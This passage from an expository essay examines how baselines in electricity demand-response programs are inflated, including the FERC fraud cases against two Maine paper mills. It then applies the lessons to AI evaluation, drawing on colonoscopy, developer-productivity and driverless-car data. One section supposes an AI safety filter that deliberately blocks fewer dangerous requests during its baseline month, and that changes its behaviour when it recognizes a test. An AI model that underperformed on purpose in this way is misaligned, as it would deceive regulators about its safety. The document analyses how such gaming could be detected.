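In the earlier ratio-correction example, using an extra 18 kWh in the morning raised the credit by 40 kWh, or about 2.2 kWh of credit per extra kWh used. At a rebate of $3 per credited kWh, each extra morning kWh earns the customer $6.67 and costs 20 cents.

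Each extra kWh earns the same amount, so a customer who gains from the first has no reason to stop before reaching the cap. With a 20 percent cap, the customer would use an extra 36 kWh that morning, costing $7.20. Its credit would rise by 80 kWh, worth $240, even if it cut nothing in the afternoon. The cap limits the buyer's loss, but a customer who can control its load will aim to reach it. Raising the cap to 40 percent, as Bode and Ciccone recommended for California homes, would double the possible gain.

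The result depends on the price the buyer pays. At 10 cents per kWh, each extra morning kWh earns about 22 cents and costs 20, so customers have hardly any reason to inflate their baselines. Hot weather also leaves less room for inflating them, because extra use adds nothing if the heat alone has already pushed the correction to the cap.

### When a controller makes the decision

A battery controller can calculate the value of an extra kWh every day, which few people would do. *Model Predictive Control-Based Battery Scheduling and Incentives to Manipulate Demand Response Baselines* (Ellman and Xiao, 2019) simulates a home in Honolulu with solar panels, two Tesla batteries that together store 27 kWh, and a controller that minimizes the household's bill minus its demand-response payments.

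The program, modeled on one in Hawaii, can call up to 104 events a year, all between 5 and 9 p.m. It pays for the household's average reduction over each month's events. Every day the controller plans 35 days ahead, using possible schedules of future events, but carries out only the first day of the plan. In week-long tests where Ellman and Xiao could calculate the best possible schedule, this approach came within about 3 percent of the lowest cost.

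Without the program, the home takes about 0.1 kW from the grid in the evening because the battery covers most of its needs. With a payment of $2 per kW per month, its baseline rises to 1.1 kW. During events its use falls to −0.4 kW, so it sends power to the grid. The apparent reduction is 1.5 kW, but the true reduction is 0.5 kW. Ellman and Xiao attribute 66 percent of the year's apparent reduction to baseline inflation. At $10 per kW, the baseline reaches 4.8 kW and use during events falls to −1.7 kW. The true reduction more than triples, to 1.8 kW, but inflation now accounts for 73 percent of the apparent reduction.

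The share also varied over the year. At the $2 payment, it was 3 percent in January, when events were unlikely, and 94 percent in October, when hot weather made them much more likely.

The controller does this without aiming to deceive. It draws power on ordinary evenings because that lowers the household's net cost, just as storing solar power at noon does. Ellman and Xiao point out that the household may not know this is happening. An investigator might find no plan to cheat in the software or the household's messages, even though most of the reduction the utility paid for did not exist.

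The 66 percent figure is uncertain because the true counterfactual can be ambiguous, even in a simulation. Without the program, many battery schedules would have given the household the same lowest bill, and some of them would have drawn more power in the evening. Ellman and Xiao chose a schedule that uses the battery to avoid buying power whenever possible, because it is simple and realistic. If they had chosen one with higher evening use, less of the baseline would have counted as inflated.

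### A randomized trial in Anaheim

These results all describe what a customer would do if it understood the incentives and acted on them. Researchers can test whether real customers do this by comparing people who were offered a rebate with people who were not. Wolak (2006), in *Residential customer response to real-time pricing*, made this comparison in a randomized controlled trial with households in Anaheim, California.

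Saving electricity on the days that determine a household's baseline reduces its later rebates. Borenstein reports that Wolak found this effect to be significant in Anaheim. He also reports that in Wolak's work and other studies, most people who collected rebates for using less were "free riders" who would have used less anyway. Some, for instance, happened to be away from home that day.

Randomization strengthens this evidence. Both groups had the same weather, and neither was made up of people who chose the rebate because it suited them. But the trial cannot easily show why households behaved as they did. Some may have run the air conditioner to raise their baselines. Others may have stopped trying to save electricity on days without a rebate, or moved their laundry from an event day to an ordinary one. All three raise the baseline, but only the first is an attempt to game the program.

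### Choosing the reference days in PJM

Large customers in a wholesale market can also shift their baselines by choosing when to offer a reduction. PJM's highest-4-of-5 rule skipped days on which a customer had sold a reduction, so the customer's choice of when to sell also determined which days would count toward its baseline.

Chen and Kleit (2016), in *Money for Nothing?*, illustrate this with a ship factory that uses 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) an hour to make steel on Mondays and Tuesdays, and 60 to assemble ships from Wednesday to Friday. If it offers a reduction of 40 at a low price on each assembly day, only Mondays and Tuesdays remain in its reference period, so its baseline is 100. It then gets paid for a cut of 40 without changing anything. In the notation of the first section, Y and Y0 are both 60 and B is 100.

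This method costs the factory nothing because it uses no extra electricity. Ellman and Xiao's formula, in which a customer weighs the gain against the cost of extra use, does not cover it. An auditor looking for unusual consumption would find none.

This happened in New England in 2007. The baseline there averaged a customer's use over the last ten days without a sale, however far back those days were. Chen and Kleit describe how some participants offered reductions at low prices on most days, leaving out only a few summer days of high use, which kept their baselines near summer levels all year. Some participants with their own generators also ran them less on the reference days, so they drew more power from the grid. FERC later investigated and imposed penalties.

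To test whether such behavior was common in PJM, Chen and Kleit examined 71 participants around Philadelphia from January 2010 to August 2011. The data covered 25,679 participant-hours, each representing one participant selling a reduction for one hour. Their test uses days when the weather turns mild after a hot spell. Wholesale prices are low on such days, so a customer who would have to make a real effort to cut its use has little reason to sell. But its baseline still comes from the hot days and exceeds its current needs, so it can be paid for a reduction without making one. Selling on the cheap mild day after skipping the expensive hot ones is therefore hard to explain unless the customer is taking advantage of its baseline.

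Chen and Kleit found that baselines could be systematically higher than participants' estimated normal use, especially for participants with more experience of the program. They also found that the suspicious pattern of selling grew over time and was widespread among experienced participants. They concluded that manipulation was the likely cause. At the time, PJM subtracted part of the retail rate from the market price it paid for reductions. The 2011 FERC rule ended that deduction, which increased the reward for an inflated baseline.

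Other explanations are possible. A business may find it easier to cut its use on a mild day, when its staff can manage without air conditioning, and might prefer to sell then without meaning to exploit its baseline. Some participants also left the program during the study. If those who made little money were more likely to leave, the experienced group would contain more customers whose baselines were too high, even if nobody had learned to manipulate them. Taking the highest four of five days also tends to produce a high baseline on ordinary days.

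Chen and Kleit also had a serious gap in their data. They could see electricity use only when participants were selling reductions, so they had to estimate normal use with a model and could not directly check whether anyone had wasted electricity on the reference days. The 25,679 hours of data also provide much less independent evidence than that many unrelated observations would, because they came from 71 participants whose habits recur from hour to hour. The study is good evidence that many customers sold on days when their baselines favored them, but weaker evidence that they planned it. Participants could have asked PJM to correct their baselines for temperature but seldom did, which fits either manipulation or reluctance to do the paperwork.

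### Savings that spill over in Sacramento

A trial in Sacramento, California, shows that a baseline can also be badly wrong when nobody has a reason to manipulate it. Instead of paying customers for reductions, the city's utility raised the price to 75 cents per kWh between 4 and 7 p.m. on event days and charged about 9 to 17 cents at other times. Some economists prefer this system because it needs no baseline to calculate a bill. Bushnell, Hobbs and Wolak (2009), in *When It Comes to Demand Response, Is FERC Its Own Worst Enemy?*, warned that an emphasis on programs with "unverifiable baselines" could crowd out genuine responses to price.

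*Spillover as a Cause of Bias in Baseline Evaluation Methods* (Todd, Cappers and colleagues, 2019) used the trial to test a baseline rule. The utility had assigned households at random, so a control group on the normal rate showed what participants would have used without the program. For 23 event days over two summers, the researchers also calculated a baseline from the four highest-use days of the last five ordinary weekdays, corrected for use earlier on the event day. No household's bill depended on this baseline, so nobody could gain by inflating it.

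The baseline was too low on almost every event day. For households the utility had enrolled automatically, the baseline method detected on average only 39 percent of the savings measured against the control group. For volunteers, it detected 46 percent. It underestimated the savings on 21 of the 23 days for the automatic group and on 22 for the volunteers.

Much of the error came from spillover. Households had also reduced their use between 4 and 7 p.m. on ordinary days, when electricity was slightly cheaper than on the normal rate. Suppose a household would have used 3.0 kWh an hour without the program. It sets its thermostat a little higher every summer afternoon, which lowers its use on ordinary days to 2.7. During an event it cuts back further, to 2.4. The baseline is then 2.7, so the apparent reduction is 0.3, but the true reduction is 0.6.

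Todd and colleagues suggest several reasons people might do this. Setting a thermostat once takes less attention than responding to each event, and someone who starts the dishwasher later in the evening may form a habit. People may also worry about missing a notice and paying the high price. The trial did not test which reasons mattered most.

Spillover accounted for 0.12 kWh of the average hourly error of 0.21 kWh in the automatic group. It was larger among the volunteers, who were probably more interested in saving electricity, and accounted for 0.26 kWh of their average hourly error of 0.33 kWh. Todd and colleagues did not identify the source of the remaining error. Their estimates of spillover into the hours before 4 p.m., which affect the same-day correction, were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

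The researchers then tried a baseline that used only data from before the program began, adjusted for temperature. The average error fell to 0.09 kWh an hour in the automatic group and 0.10 among the volunteers, which is consistent with spillover causing part of the error. But the differences between the two methods were not statistically significant, and data from before a program become less useful as households change.

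Whether the ordinary baseline was wrong also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Todd and colleagues wanted to know what the program as a whole had achieved, so the right comparison was a summer without it. If the utility wants to know only what today's event added, the household's new thermostat setting is part of the starting point, and 2.7 kWh is the correct baseline. The same problem arose with the pharmacists who learned from their AI system.

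Spillover of this kind lowers the baseline, while gaming raises it. In a program that pays rebates, both could happen at once, even in the same household, and cancel out. If an evaluator found that the average baseline was about right, some customers could still have inflated theirs.

Automation may raise customers' baselines. Todd and colleagues note that devices that respond only to events could produce larger cuts during events and smaller savings on ordinary days. That would remove some of the spillover that now keeps baselines low. If the same devices also maximize rebates, as Ellman and Xiao's battery controller does, they will increase use on ordinary days. A baseline rule that underpays households who adjust their thermostats by hand could then overpay the same households once software makes the adjustments.

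## What regulators have punished, and on what test

Chen and Kleit found that customers in PJM sold reductions on days when their baselines favored them, but could not tell why. FERC can demand emails and question managers under oath, and in 2013 it used that kind of evidence to find that a paper mill in Maine had committed fraud by inflating its baseline.

### Lincoln Paper and Tissue

FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) describes how the Lincoln Paper and Tissue mill acted in a program that paid large customers to draw less power from the grid. The mill joined the program, run by ISO New England, in July 2007. It used about 20 megawatts (MW) day and night, buying about 16 MW from the grid and making the rest with its own steam generator.

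Under the program, a customer could offer each day to cut its electricity use between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. on the next weekday, at any price from $50 to $1,000 per MWh. The operator accepted the offer if the market price was higher, and paid the market price for the difference between the customer's baseline and its metered use. The meter recorded only what the customer drew from the grid, so a mill that ran its own generator harder would appear to use less electricity.

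The operator calculated the first baseline by averaging each hour's use over the customer's first five business days. After that, it updated the baseline daily, except on days when it had accepted an offer. If w is the weight on the newest day, the rule was

new baseline = (1 − w) × old baseline + w × today's use, on a day without an accepted offer

new baseline = old baseline, on a day with one

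(Chen and Kleit describe the rule more simply, as an average of ten days without a sale.) A customer whose offers the operator accepted every day could therefore keep its first baseline indefinitely. Suppose the newest day has a weight of one tenth and the baseline starts 3 MW too high. The excess shrinks to about 1 MW after ten days without a sale, but stays at 3 MW if the customer sells every day.

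Lincoln's five days fell in late July. Shortly before 7 each morning, the mill turned its generator down by 3 MW and bought the missing power from the grid, which raised its grid use from about 16 MW to 19 MW during the measured hours. Just after 6 p.m. it turned the generator back up. The extra power cost about $10,000, or roughly $60 per MWh, and the mill could have generated it for less.

From August 1 the mill ran its generator as usual. It offered a cut for almost every weekday, nearly always at the $50 minimum, and the market price was nearly always higher. It had confirmed with Constellation NewEnergy, the company that enrolled it in the program, that accepted offers would freeze its baseline. Over six months it failed to sell a cut on only seven days, five of them because it missed the deadline for offers. Those seven days let its baseline fall from 19.39 MW to 17.73 MW.

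At the start, Y and Y0 were both about 16 MW and B was about 19, so the entire 3 MW credit was baseline error. The operator paid $5,015 for the first day, which covered half the cost of setting the baseline. By February 2008 it had paid $445,901. Constellation kept 15 percent, and Lincoln received $379,016, or 38 times what it had spent. In Ellman and Xiao's formula, the value of extra use on a reference day grows without limit as events become certain. Lincoln could turn almost any weekday into an event by offering at the minimum price.

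Because the baseline was frozen, the mill also received payments for an unrelated investment. In late 2007 Lincoln started up a larger generator, which further reduced its need for grid power. In *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission v. Silkman*, a federal court ruling on the case, Woodlock (2016) recounts FERC's allegation that about 40 percent of the payments came in the two months after the startup. Even an honestly measured initial baseline would have produced some of this error, because it could not adjust to the new equipment while the mill kept selling.

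### The change to the minimum offer

ISO New England responded in February 2008 by raising the minimum offer. It kept the baseline formula because it expected that designing and approving a new one could take more than a year. The new minimum followed fuel prices and rose from $50 on February 8 to $121 on February 11. At that level, the market price would often be below the minimum, so customers would sell less often and their baselines would move toward their actual use. ISO New England accepted Lincoln's last offer on February 7.

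The higher minimum still let a customer inflate its first five days, but it made the inflation wear off. It also prevented honest customers from selling some cuts that were worth buying. For example, a factory willing to cut its use for $70 per MWh could no longer sell that cut when the market price was $100.

### Lincoln's defenses

Lincoln admitted that it had turned its generator down but denied that this was fraud. It argued that no rule governed how it ran the mill during the five days and that nobody had defined "normal" operation. It also argued that FERC did not state that a baseline should reflect normal use until 2008, after the payments had ended.

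FERC replied that the procedure only required a customer to operate as it routinely would. It also held that a company can commit fraud without breaking a specific rule, because FERC does not have to foresee and ban every kind of fraud. Woodlock agreed that Lincoln had fair notice. The program's published terms ruled out paying for reductions "that would have been scheduled in any event", and Lincoln had gone back to what it would have done without the program.

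Lincoln also complained that neither Constellation nor the grid operator had warned it that its baseline was wrong, though both had its meter data. FERC answered that Lincoln had not asked either of them how to set its baseline, and had not told them that it had turned the generator down. The meter data could show that the mill was using 19 MW, but not why. Constellation did write to its customers in January 2008 that some of them might have raised their use while the operator was measuring their baselines. Lincoln considered the letter too general to be a warning and went on selling for two more weeks.

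In its defense, Lincoln argued that its generator was "pre-existing" demand response. The generator reduced the mill's demand on the grid all year, so Lincoln said the right baseline was what the mill would draw with the generator off. FERC used a different counterfactual, which was what the mill would have drawn without the program. The mill would have run the generator with or without the program, so the program paid for no additional reduction. FERC accepted that some programs pay customers for running their own generators, but it held that a customer who would run one anyway cannot shut it down to set a baseline.

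Finally, Lincoln said it had not considered the generator reliable enough to count as part of its normal operations. FERC found no document from the time that gave this reason, and the mill had relied on the generator before, during and after the five days. Poor reliability also does not explain why the mill turned the generator down at 7 every morning and back up at 6 every evening.

### The size of the penalty

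FERC ordered Lincoln to repay the $379,016 with interest and to pay a penalty of $5 million. It calculated the penalty with a points system. Fraud counted for 6 points, the loss of $445,901 for 14, and a duration of 50 to 250 days for 4. The total of 24 gave a base penalty of $2.1 million. FERC then applied multipliers of 1.6 to 3.2, partly because senior managers had taken part, and chose a figure near the middle of the resulting range. Its staff had proposed $4.4 million, but FERC raised this because the mill had been slow to hand over emails and financial data.

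Commissioner Cheryl LaFleur agreed that Lincoln had committed fraud but objected to how the penalty was calculated. She argued that the loss had grown with every day of the scheme, so adding points for duration counted the same thing twice. Without those points, the guidelines allowed a maximum penalty of $2.08 million, which LaFleur would have imposed.

Lincoln also wanted credit for the hours when its grid use fell more than 3 MW below the baseline. The operator had paid $154,702 for those hours. FERC refused the credit because the mill had not made the extra reductions deliberately and its whole participation rested on fraud. The refusal also meant that FERC did not have to estimate the true counterfactual for every hour.

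A penalty of this size should deter most customers, if they can pay it. Lincoln stood to gain about $369,000 after its costs and to lose $5.38 million if FERC caught it. On those figures, the scheme was worth trying only if the chance of getting caught was below about 7 percent.

### Rumford Paper and its consultants

Rumford Paper, another mill in Maine, did the same thing on a larger scale. The mill used about 95 MW and usually generated almost all of it. FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against Richard Silkman found that he had devised the plan. Silkman was the managing member of Competitive Energy Services (CES), which advised the mill. During its five reference days, Rumford turned its generator down by 30 to 40 MW, which cost it about $120,000. Silkman had told the mill that it could earn this back within a week. ISO New England later paid $3.34 million for cuts that never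 happened, and CES received about 5 percent of it.

Rumford's managers repeatedly asked whether the plan was legitimate, and Silkman and CES assured them that it was, according to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), which settled the case against the mill.

Rumford had a stronger argument than Lincoln that nobody had defined normal operation. It bought power from the grid at some times and sold it at others, depending on fuel and electricity prices, and Silkman challenged anyone to say what its normal baseline was. An evaluator could probably have defended a wide range of figures. But FERC could show that Rumford had distorted its baseline without deciding what the right one was, because Rumford had cut its generation only during the measured hours of the measured days, when generating power would have been cheaper than buying it.

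Silkman also argued that he could not have deceived the grid operator, because it had Rumford's meter data. After a generator failure in November 2007, the operator had even told Rumford to return to its July baseline. FERC replied that the operator did not know how Rumford had produced that baseline, so the instruction was not an endorsement.

### How the litigation ended

Neither the mills nor the consultants went to trial over whether their conduct was fraud. Rumford agreed to pay a $10 million penalty and return $2.84 million. Because it was in bankruptcy, FERC accepted a total of $3.04 million, so the mill paid only $200,000 more than it had received. If Rumford had known this in advance, the scheme would have been worth trying unless the chance of getting caught exceeded about 89 percent.

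Lincoln did not pay, so FERC had to sue in federal court, which could examine the case from the start. In April 2016 Judge Woodlock refused to dismiss FERC's lawsuits against Lincoln, Silkman and CES. A judge takes the allegations as true at that stage, so the ruling shows that such conduct can be fraud, but not that FERC had proved its case. By then Lincoln was bankrupt and had sold most of its assets. Under FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016), Lincoln admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied fraud. The $5 million penalty became a claim that ranked behind those of other creditors.

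FERC had originally fined CES $7.5 million and Silkman $1.25 million, as the Portland Press Herald reported. In January 2019, a court in Maine rejected their argument that FERC had sued too late, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Wins Statute of Limitations Fight in Market Manipulation Enforcement Case*. CES and Silkman settled in November 2020, more than 13 years after Rumford set its baseline. FERC's *All Civil Penalty Actions 2020* lists a penalty of $708,159 for CES, which also repaid its $166,841 share, and $600,000 for Silkman. The penalties total about 15 percent of the original fines.

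### What FERC has to show

FERC's rule against market manipulation requires a fraudulent scheme or false statement, a culpable state of mind, and a connection to a market that FERC regulates. The rule does not mention baselines, but FERC applied it to them in its orders against Lincoln and Silkman.

| Element | Evidence about Lincoln | Evidence about Rumford and Silkman |
|---|---|---|
| Departure from routine | Grid use rose from 16 to 19 MW in the measured hours and fell back afterwards | Grid use rose from 5–10 MW to 30–45 MW in the same hours |
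| No legitimate purpose | The mill spent $10,000 on power it could have made more cheaply | The mill spent about $120,000 in the same way |
| Intent | Lincoln checked that accepted offers would freeze its baseline, then made minimum offers almost daily | Silkman explained the plan beforehand and did not expect the mill to cut its use |

To prove manipulation, FERC does not have to show that anyone broke a specific rule on baselines. But a departure from routine is not enough by itself, since a mill might turn its generator down for repairs. FERC's staff conceded that constant low offers alone would not be manipulation either.

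The wasted money was especially useful evidence because it helped show both purpose and intent. FERC could find no reason for Lincoln to spend the $10,000 except to raise its baseline, so it inferred that this was the mill's intent. Woodlock accepted this reasoning and noted that the spending would have been irrational without the program's payments.

The same reasoning works less well when inflating a baseline is cheap. The customer in Ellman and Xiao's New York simulation loses only 2 cents per kWh by charging a battery, which would be hard to notice on a bill. Chen and Kleit's ship factory wastes nothing, because it raises its baseline by choosing when to sell. FERC could still argue that the factory lied when it offered a cut it did not plan to make. FERC made that argument about Lincoln's daily offers, but in that case it also had the generator records.

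Evidence of restraint does not necessarily clear a suspect. Silkman pointed out that during two generator failures he had advised Rumford to make offers that reduced what it was paid. FERC answered that someone committing fraud has many reasons not to take every possible dollar, including to avoid discovery.

### Other false claims

A seller with an accurate baseline can still collect money for promising a cut that it cannot deliver or that would have happened anyway.

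A case about the lights at a Baltimore stadium falls between a false baseline and a false ability to cut power use. In June 2013 FERC approved a settlement with Enerwise, an aggregator that had enrolled the Maryland Stadium Authority in a PJM program. The authority was a "guaranteed load drop" customer, according to Troutman Energy Report, a law firm's news site. Suppose the lights use 1 MW and would normally be off on a weekday afternoon. If the staff turn them on just before a demand-response event and off when it starts, the meter records a drop of 1 MW. The stadium can cut its use by that much, but the grid is no better off than if the lights had stayed off.

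Other cases have concerned whether sellers could deliver the cuts in electricity use they had sold. Voltus, an aggregator, settled for $18 million, and the steelmaker Big River Steel for $21 million. A better baseline formula does little to prevent this kind of false claim. A buyer that pays in advance for a cut it may never call on can go a long time without learning whether the seller could deliver it. The grid operator in the Midwest has since introduced stricter tests and penalties.

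In its largest case of this kind, FERC accused a company of taking credit for savings it had not caused. American Efficient sold energy savings in the capacity markets of PJM and MISO, the operator in the Midwest. In April 2026 FERC (2026) ordered the company and its affiliates to pay $722 million in penalties and repay about $410 million. FERC found that American Efficient had paid retailers and manufacturers pennies or less for sales data on efficient products, then claimed credit for energy reductions it "played no role in producing".

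The savings could be real and still fail the test of additionality. Suppose a shop sells 1,000 efficient light bulbs a month, and each uses 50 watts less than the bulb it replaces. While all of them are on, the customers use 50 kilowatts less than before. If the shop would have sold the same 1,000 bulbs without American Efficient's payment, the company caused none of that reduction. The customers' meters would show the same drop whether or not the payment had any effect, so meter readings alone can't settle the question.

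American Efficient called FERC's allegations "meritless", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Feds Fine Durham-Based Energy Efficiency Company $722 Million*. Utility Dive reported that the company has said it works with manufacturers and retailers to encourage people to adopt efficient products. The factual question is how many additional efficient products people bought because of the payments. A payment of less than a cent seems unlikely to have changed many purchases, but comparing sales with those at similar shops that received no payment would give better evidence than the size of the payment.

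American Efficient had sued in January 2025 to stop FERC's proceeding, arguing that it violated the right to a jury trial. A federal judge refused to halt it that November, reasoning that the company could still get a full new hearing in court (Steptoe, *District Court Rules That FERC Enforcement Proceedings Do Not Violate the Constitutional Right to Trial by Jury*). If the company did not pay within 60 days of the April 2026 order, FERC had to sue to collect (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Orders American Efficient to Pay $1.1 Billion*, 2026).

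American Efficient filed for bankruptcy in July 2026 (Sorg, 2026, *North Carolina Energy Company Accused of Fraud Files for Bankruptcy*). As of late 2026, FERC's findings had apparently not gone to trial. The bankruptcy may not prevent a trial, since the court handling Lincoln's bankruptcy allowed FERC's case to continue, but it makes full payment less likely. FERC still treats such cases as a priority. When it released its annual enforcement report in November 2026, it emphasized protecting consumers from fraud and market manipulation that raise energy costs.

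### Applying the test to an AI system

Suppose an AI system screens requests for help with cyberattacks and normally blocks 95 of every 100 dangerous ones. During the month used as its baseline, it blocks only 90, and afterwards it goes back to 95. The number that get through falls from 10 to 5, so the developer can report that the system has halved the harm, although it is no better than it was before the baseline month.

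A regulator would need logs from before, during and after the baseline month to show a departure from routine, with enough detail to compare similar requests. In Maine, the grid operator had the mills' meter readings. An AI developer may hold the only copy of its system's logs, so someone else would need to receive a copy before any dispute begins. The logs would also need to record each change to the model, its instructions and its tools, because otherwise the developer could attribute any dip to an update. As in Rumford's case, the regulator would not have to settle what the normal blocking rate is, because a dip that begins and ends with the measurement period is suspicious whatever the normal rate is.

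The regulator would then ask whether the dip had a legitimate purpose. If the looser screening also blocked fewer harmless requests, the developer might have had a good reason for it. If more dangerous requests got through and nothing else improved, the dip would look more like Lincoln's $10,000.

Intent is harder to establish for an AI system. FERC had emails and managers' testimony, but a system trained on its measured improvement could learn to perform worse in the baseline period without anyone having planned it. Ellman and Xiao's battery controller inflated its baseline in much the same way. A regulator could ask, as a stand-in for intent, whether the system would have behaved differently if the baseline had no effect on its reward.

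An investigator cannot rerun July 2007 at a paper mill, but can run copies of an AI system on the same requests. If the copies block 95 requests when told that the results will not count toward a baseline, and 90 when told that they will, the baseline explains the difference. This test can miss a habit that the system learned in training and follows regardless of its instructions. To detect that, the investigator might have to compare the system with a version trained without the incentive, which would cost far more. A system that recognizes the test might also change its behavior.

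The regulator could instead examine what the developer knew. FERC's rule covers reckless conduct as well as deliberate fraud, although FERC did not need to rely on recklessness against Lincoln. If an evaluator warns a developer that its system is distorting the baseline, and the developer keeps claiming credit, the system's intent matters less.

A regulator also needs someone to hold responsible. FERC's rule applies to any "entity", which Woodlock thought probably includes individuals as well as companies. He also held that the rule does not cover those who only help someone else commit fraud. The case against Silkman and CES survived because FERC alleged they had themselves sent false information to the grid operator.

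That limit could leave a gap for AI. Suppose a developer's system distorts the baseline, and a hospital that uses the system reports the resulting safety figures. The hospital did not intend to deceive anyone, and the developer made no false statement, so a regulator might be unable to penalize either. A rule for AI systems would need to make a named firm or person responsible for the baseline in advance. Given what happened with the two mills, the regulator should also check that this firm or person could afford the penalty.

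## How a deployed AI changes what it is compared with

The Maine mills could inflate their own baselines, but they had little influence on how other customers used electricity. A deployed AI system can change its own record and also the people and rival systems that evaluators compare it with.

### Doctors who have worked with AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for and removes adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports this rate for 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. In late 2021 the centers introduced software that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. From then on, the software was on some days and off others, on a randomized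 schedule.

In the three months before the software arrived, doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 25.3 percent with the software on and 22.4 percent with it off.

A higher rate is better here, so the AI's benefit is the rate with AI minus the unaided rate. The rate with AI is 25.3% in both comparisons, but the benefit is about −3 percentage points (25.3 − 28.4) against unaided doctors before deployment and about +3 points against unaided doctors after deployment.

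The 6-point fall in the unaided rate is statistically distinguishable from zero (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points), but neither 3-point figure is. The study is therefore better evidence that the comparator changed than that the software helped or harmed patients.

If working with AI caused the fall, then the true counterfactual changed, as it did for the pharmacists in the first section. The 22.4 percent rate is the right baseline for estimating the effect of switching the software off tomorrow. It is too low for judging the effect of introducing the software, and using it for that purpose makes the AI look better than it is.

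Randomized trials can share this problem. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the detection rate by an average of 8.1 points, and suggest that weaker performance in the control groups might explain part of that gain. Random assignment makes the two groups of patients comparable, but it can't restore the skill of a doctor who treats both groups and has come to rely on the software.

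But other things changed in Poland at the same time. The country suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, and the centers took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have spent less time on each inspection, but the researchers had no data on inspection times. The later patients were also slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, though more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the effect.

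The fall was also uneven, from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five female doctors and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the 14 male doctors. The two centers that started with the highest rates had the largest drops, which could mean their earlier rates were high partly by chance. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per examination hardly changed. A later review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study, and listed seasonal variation among the other possible explanations for the fall.

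The same effect did not appear in a Norwegian trial. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| Doctors | Unaided, before | With AI | Unaided, after | Benefit against "before" | Benefit against "after" |
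|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | −3 points | +3 points |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | +8 points | +3 points |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | −2 points | about 0 |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors appear to have kept some of their improvement, but it nearly disappears after adjusting for differences between patients. Three of these seven doctors also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was gone were 0.93 times the odds before (interval 0.76 to 1.12). In Poland, the ratio was 0.69 (interval 0.53 to 0.89). The intervals overlap, so doctors in both countries may have lost some skill, but the experienced Norwegian doctors may also have lost none. The settings also differed, since Polish doctors working without the software knew it would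 soon be back on. A commentary on a third study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls that study's results "a reassuring signal".

These studies show that choosing a different unaided baseline can turn an AI system's measured benefit into a measured harm. They do not establish whether the AI caused the change in Poland.

### Developers who will not work without it

People who like working with AI can also distort a comparison by refusing to be in the control group. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, had this problem when it measured how much AI tools speed up software developers.

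According to Fortune, METR's first trial ran from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced developers. They listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent).

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks now took the returning developers 18 percent less time with AI, though the interval ran from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Tasks took the new developers 4 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

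METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks that METR required to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

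A study can miss most of AI's effect if developers hold back the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has six tasks that take 10 hours each without AI and 9 with it, and four that take 20 hours each without AI and 2 with it. AI reduces the total time for all ten tasks from 140 hours to 62, or by 56 percent. If the developer submits only the first six, the measured reduction is 10 percent.

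In this example, the true counterfactual doesn't change. The four missing tasks would still have taken 80 hours without AI, but the trial has no data on them. This error makes AI look less useful, whereas the weaker control group in Poland made it look more useful. METR studies developers' productivity partly because it bears on how much AI speeds up AI research. If that acceleration is a risk, a trial that misses most of the speedup makes the tools look safer than they are.

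The true counterfactual may also have changed, if developers have become slower at working without AI. One developer told METR that working the old way was "like trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber. Such a slowdown would make the measured speedup on the tasks developers do submit larger than it would have been in 2024, and the trial can't separate this effect from an improvement in the tools.

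METR is changing the design in response. Its options include shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, fixed tasks that developers cannot choose, and data on how developers work outside any trial. It also considered assigning each developer to work either with or without AI on every task, but expected even more developers to refuse to take part.

### Human drivers as a baseline for driverless cars

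The most detailed public comparison between a deployed AI and people comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Through June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with a benchmark for human drivers:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
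| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles on surface streets. For crashes with any injury, it raises the human rate to account for the 32 percent that people do not report to the police. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and the reduction would be about 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo does not correct the other two outcomes, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are.

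To set its benchmark, Waymo weights the human crash rate in each part of a city by the share of its own miles driven there. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. If Waymo does half its driving in each area, the benchmark is 4. If it moves to 80 percent downtown, the benchmark rises to 5.2. Where Waymo drives therefore changes the baseline. This is appropriate because the fleet should be compared with human drivers in the same areas.

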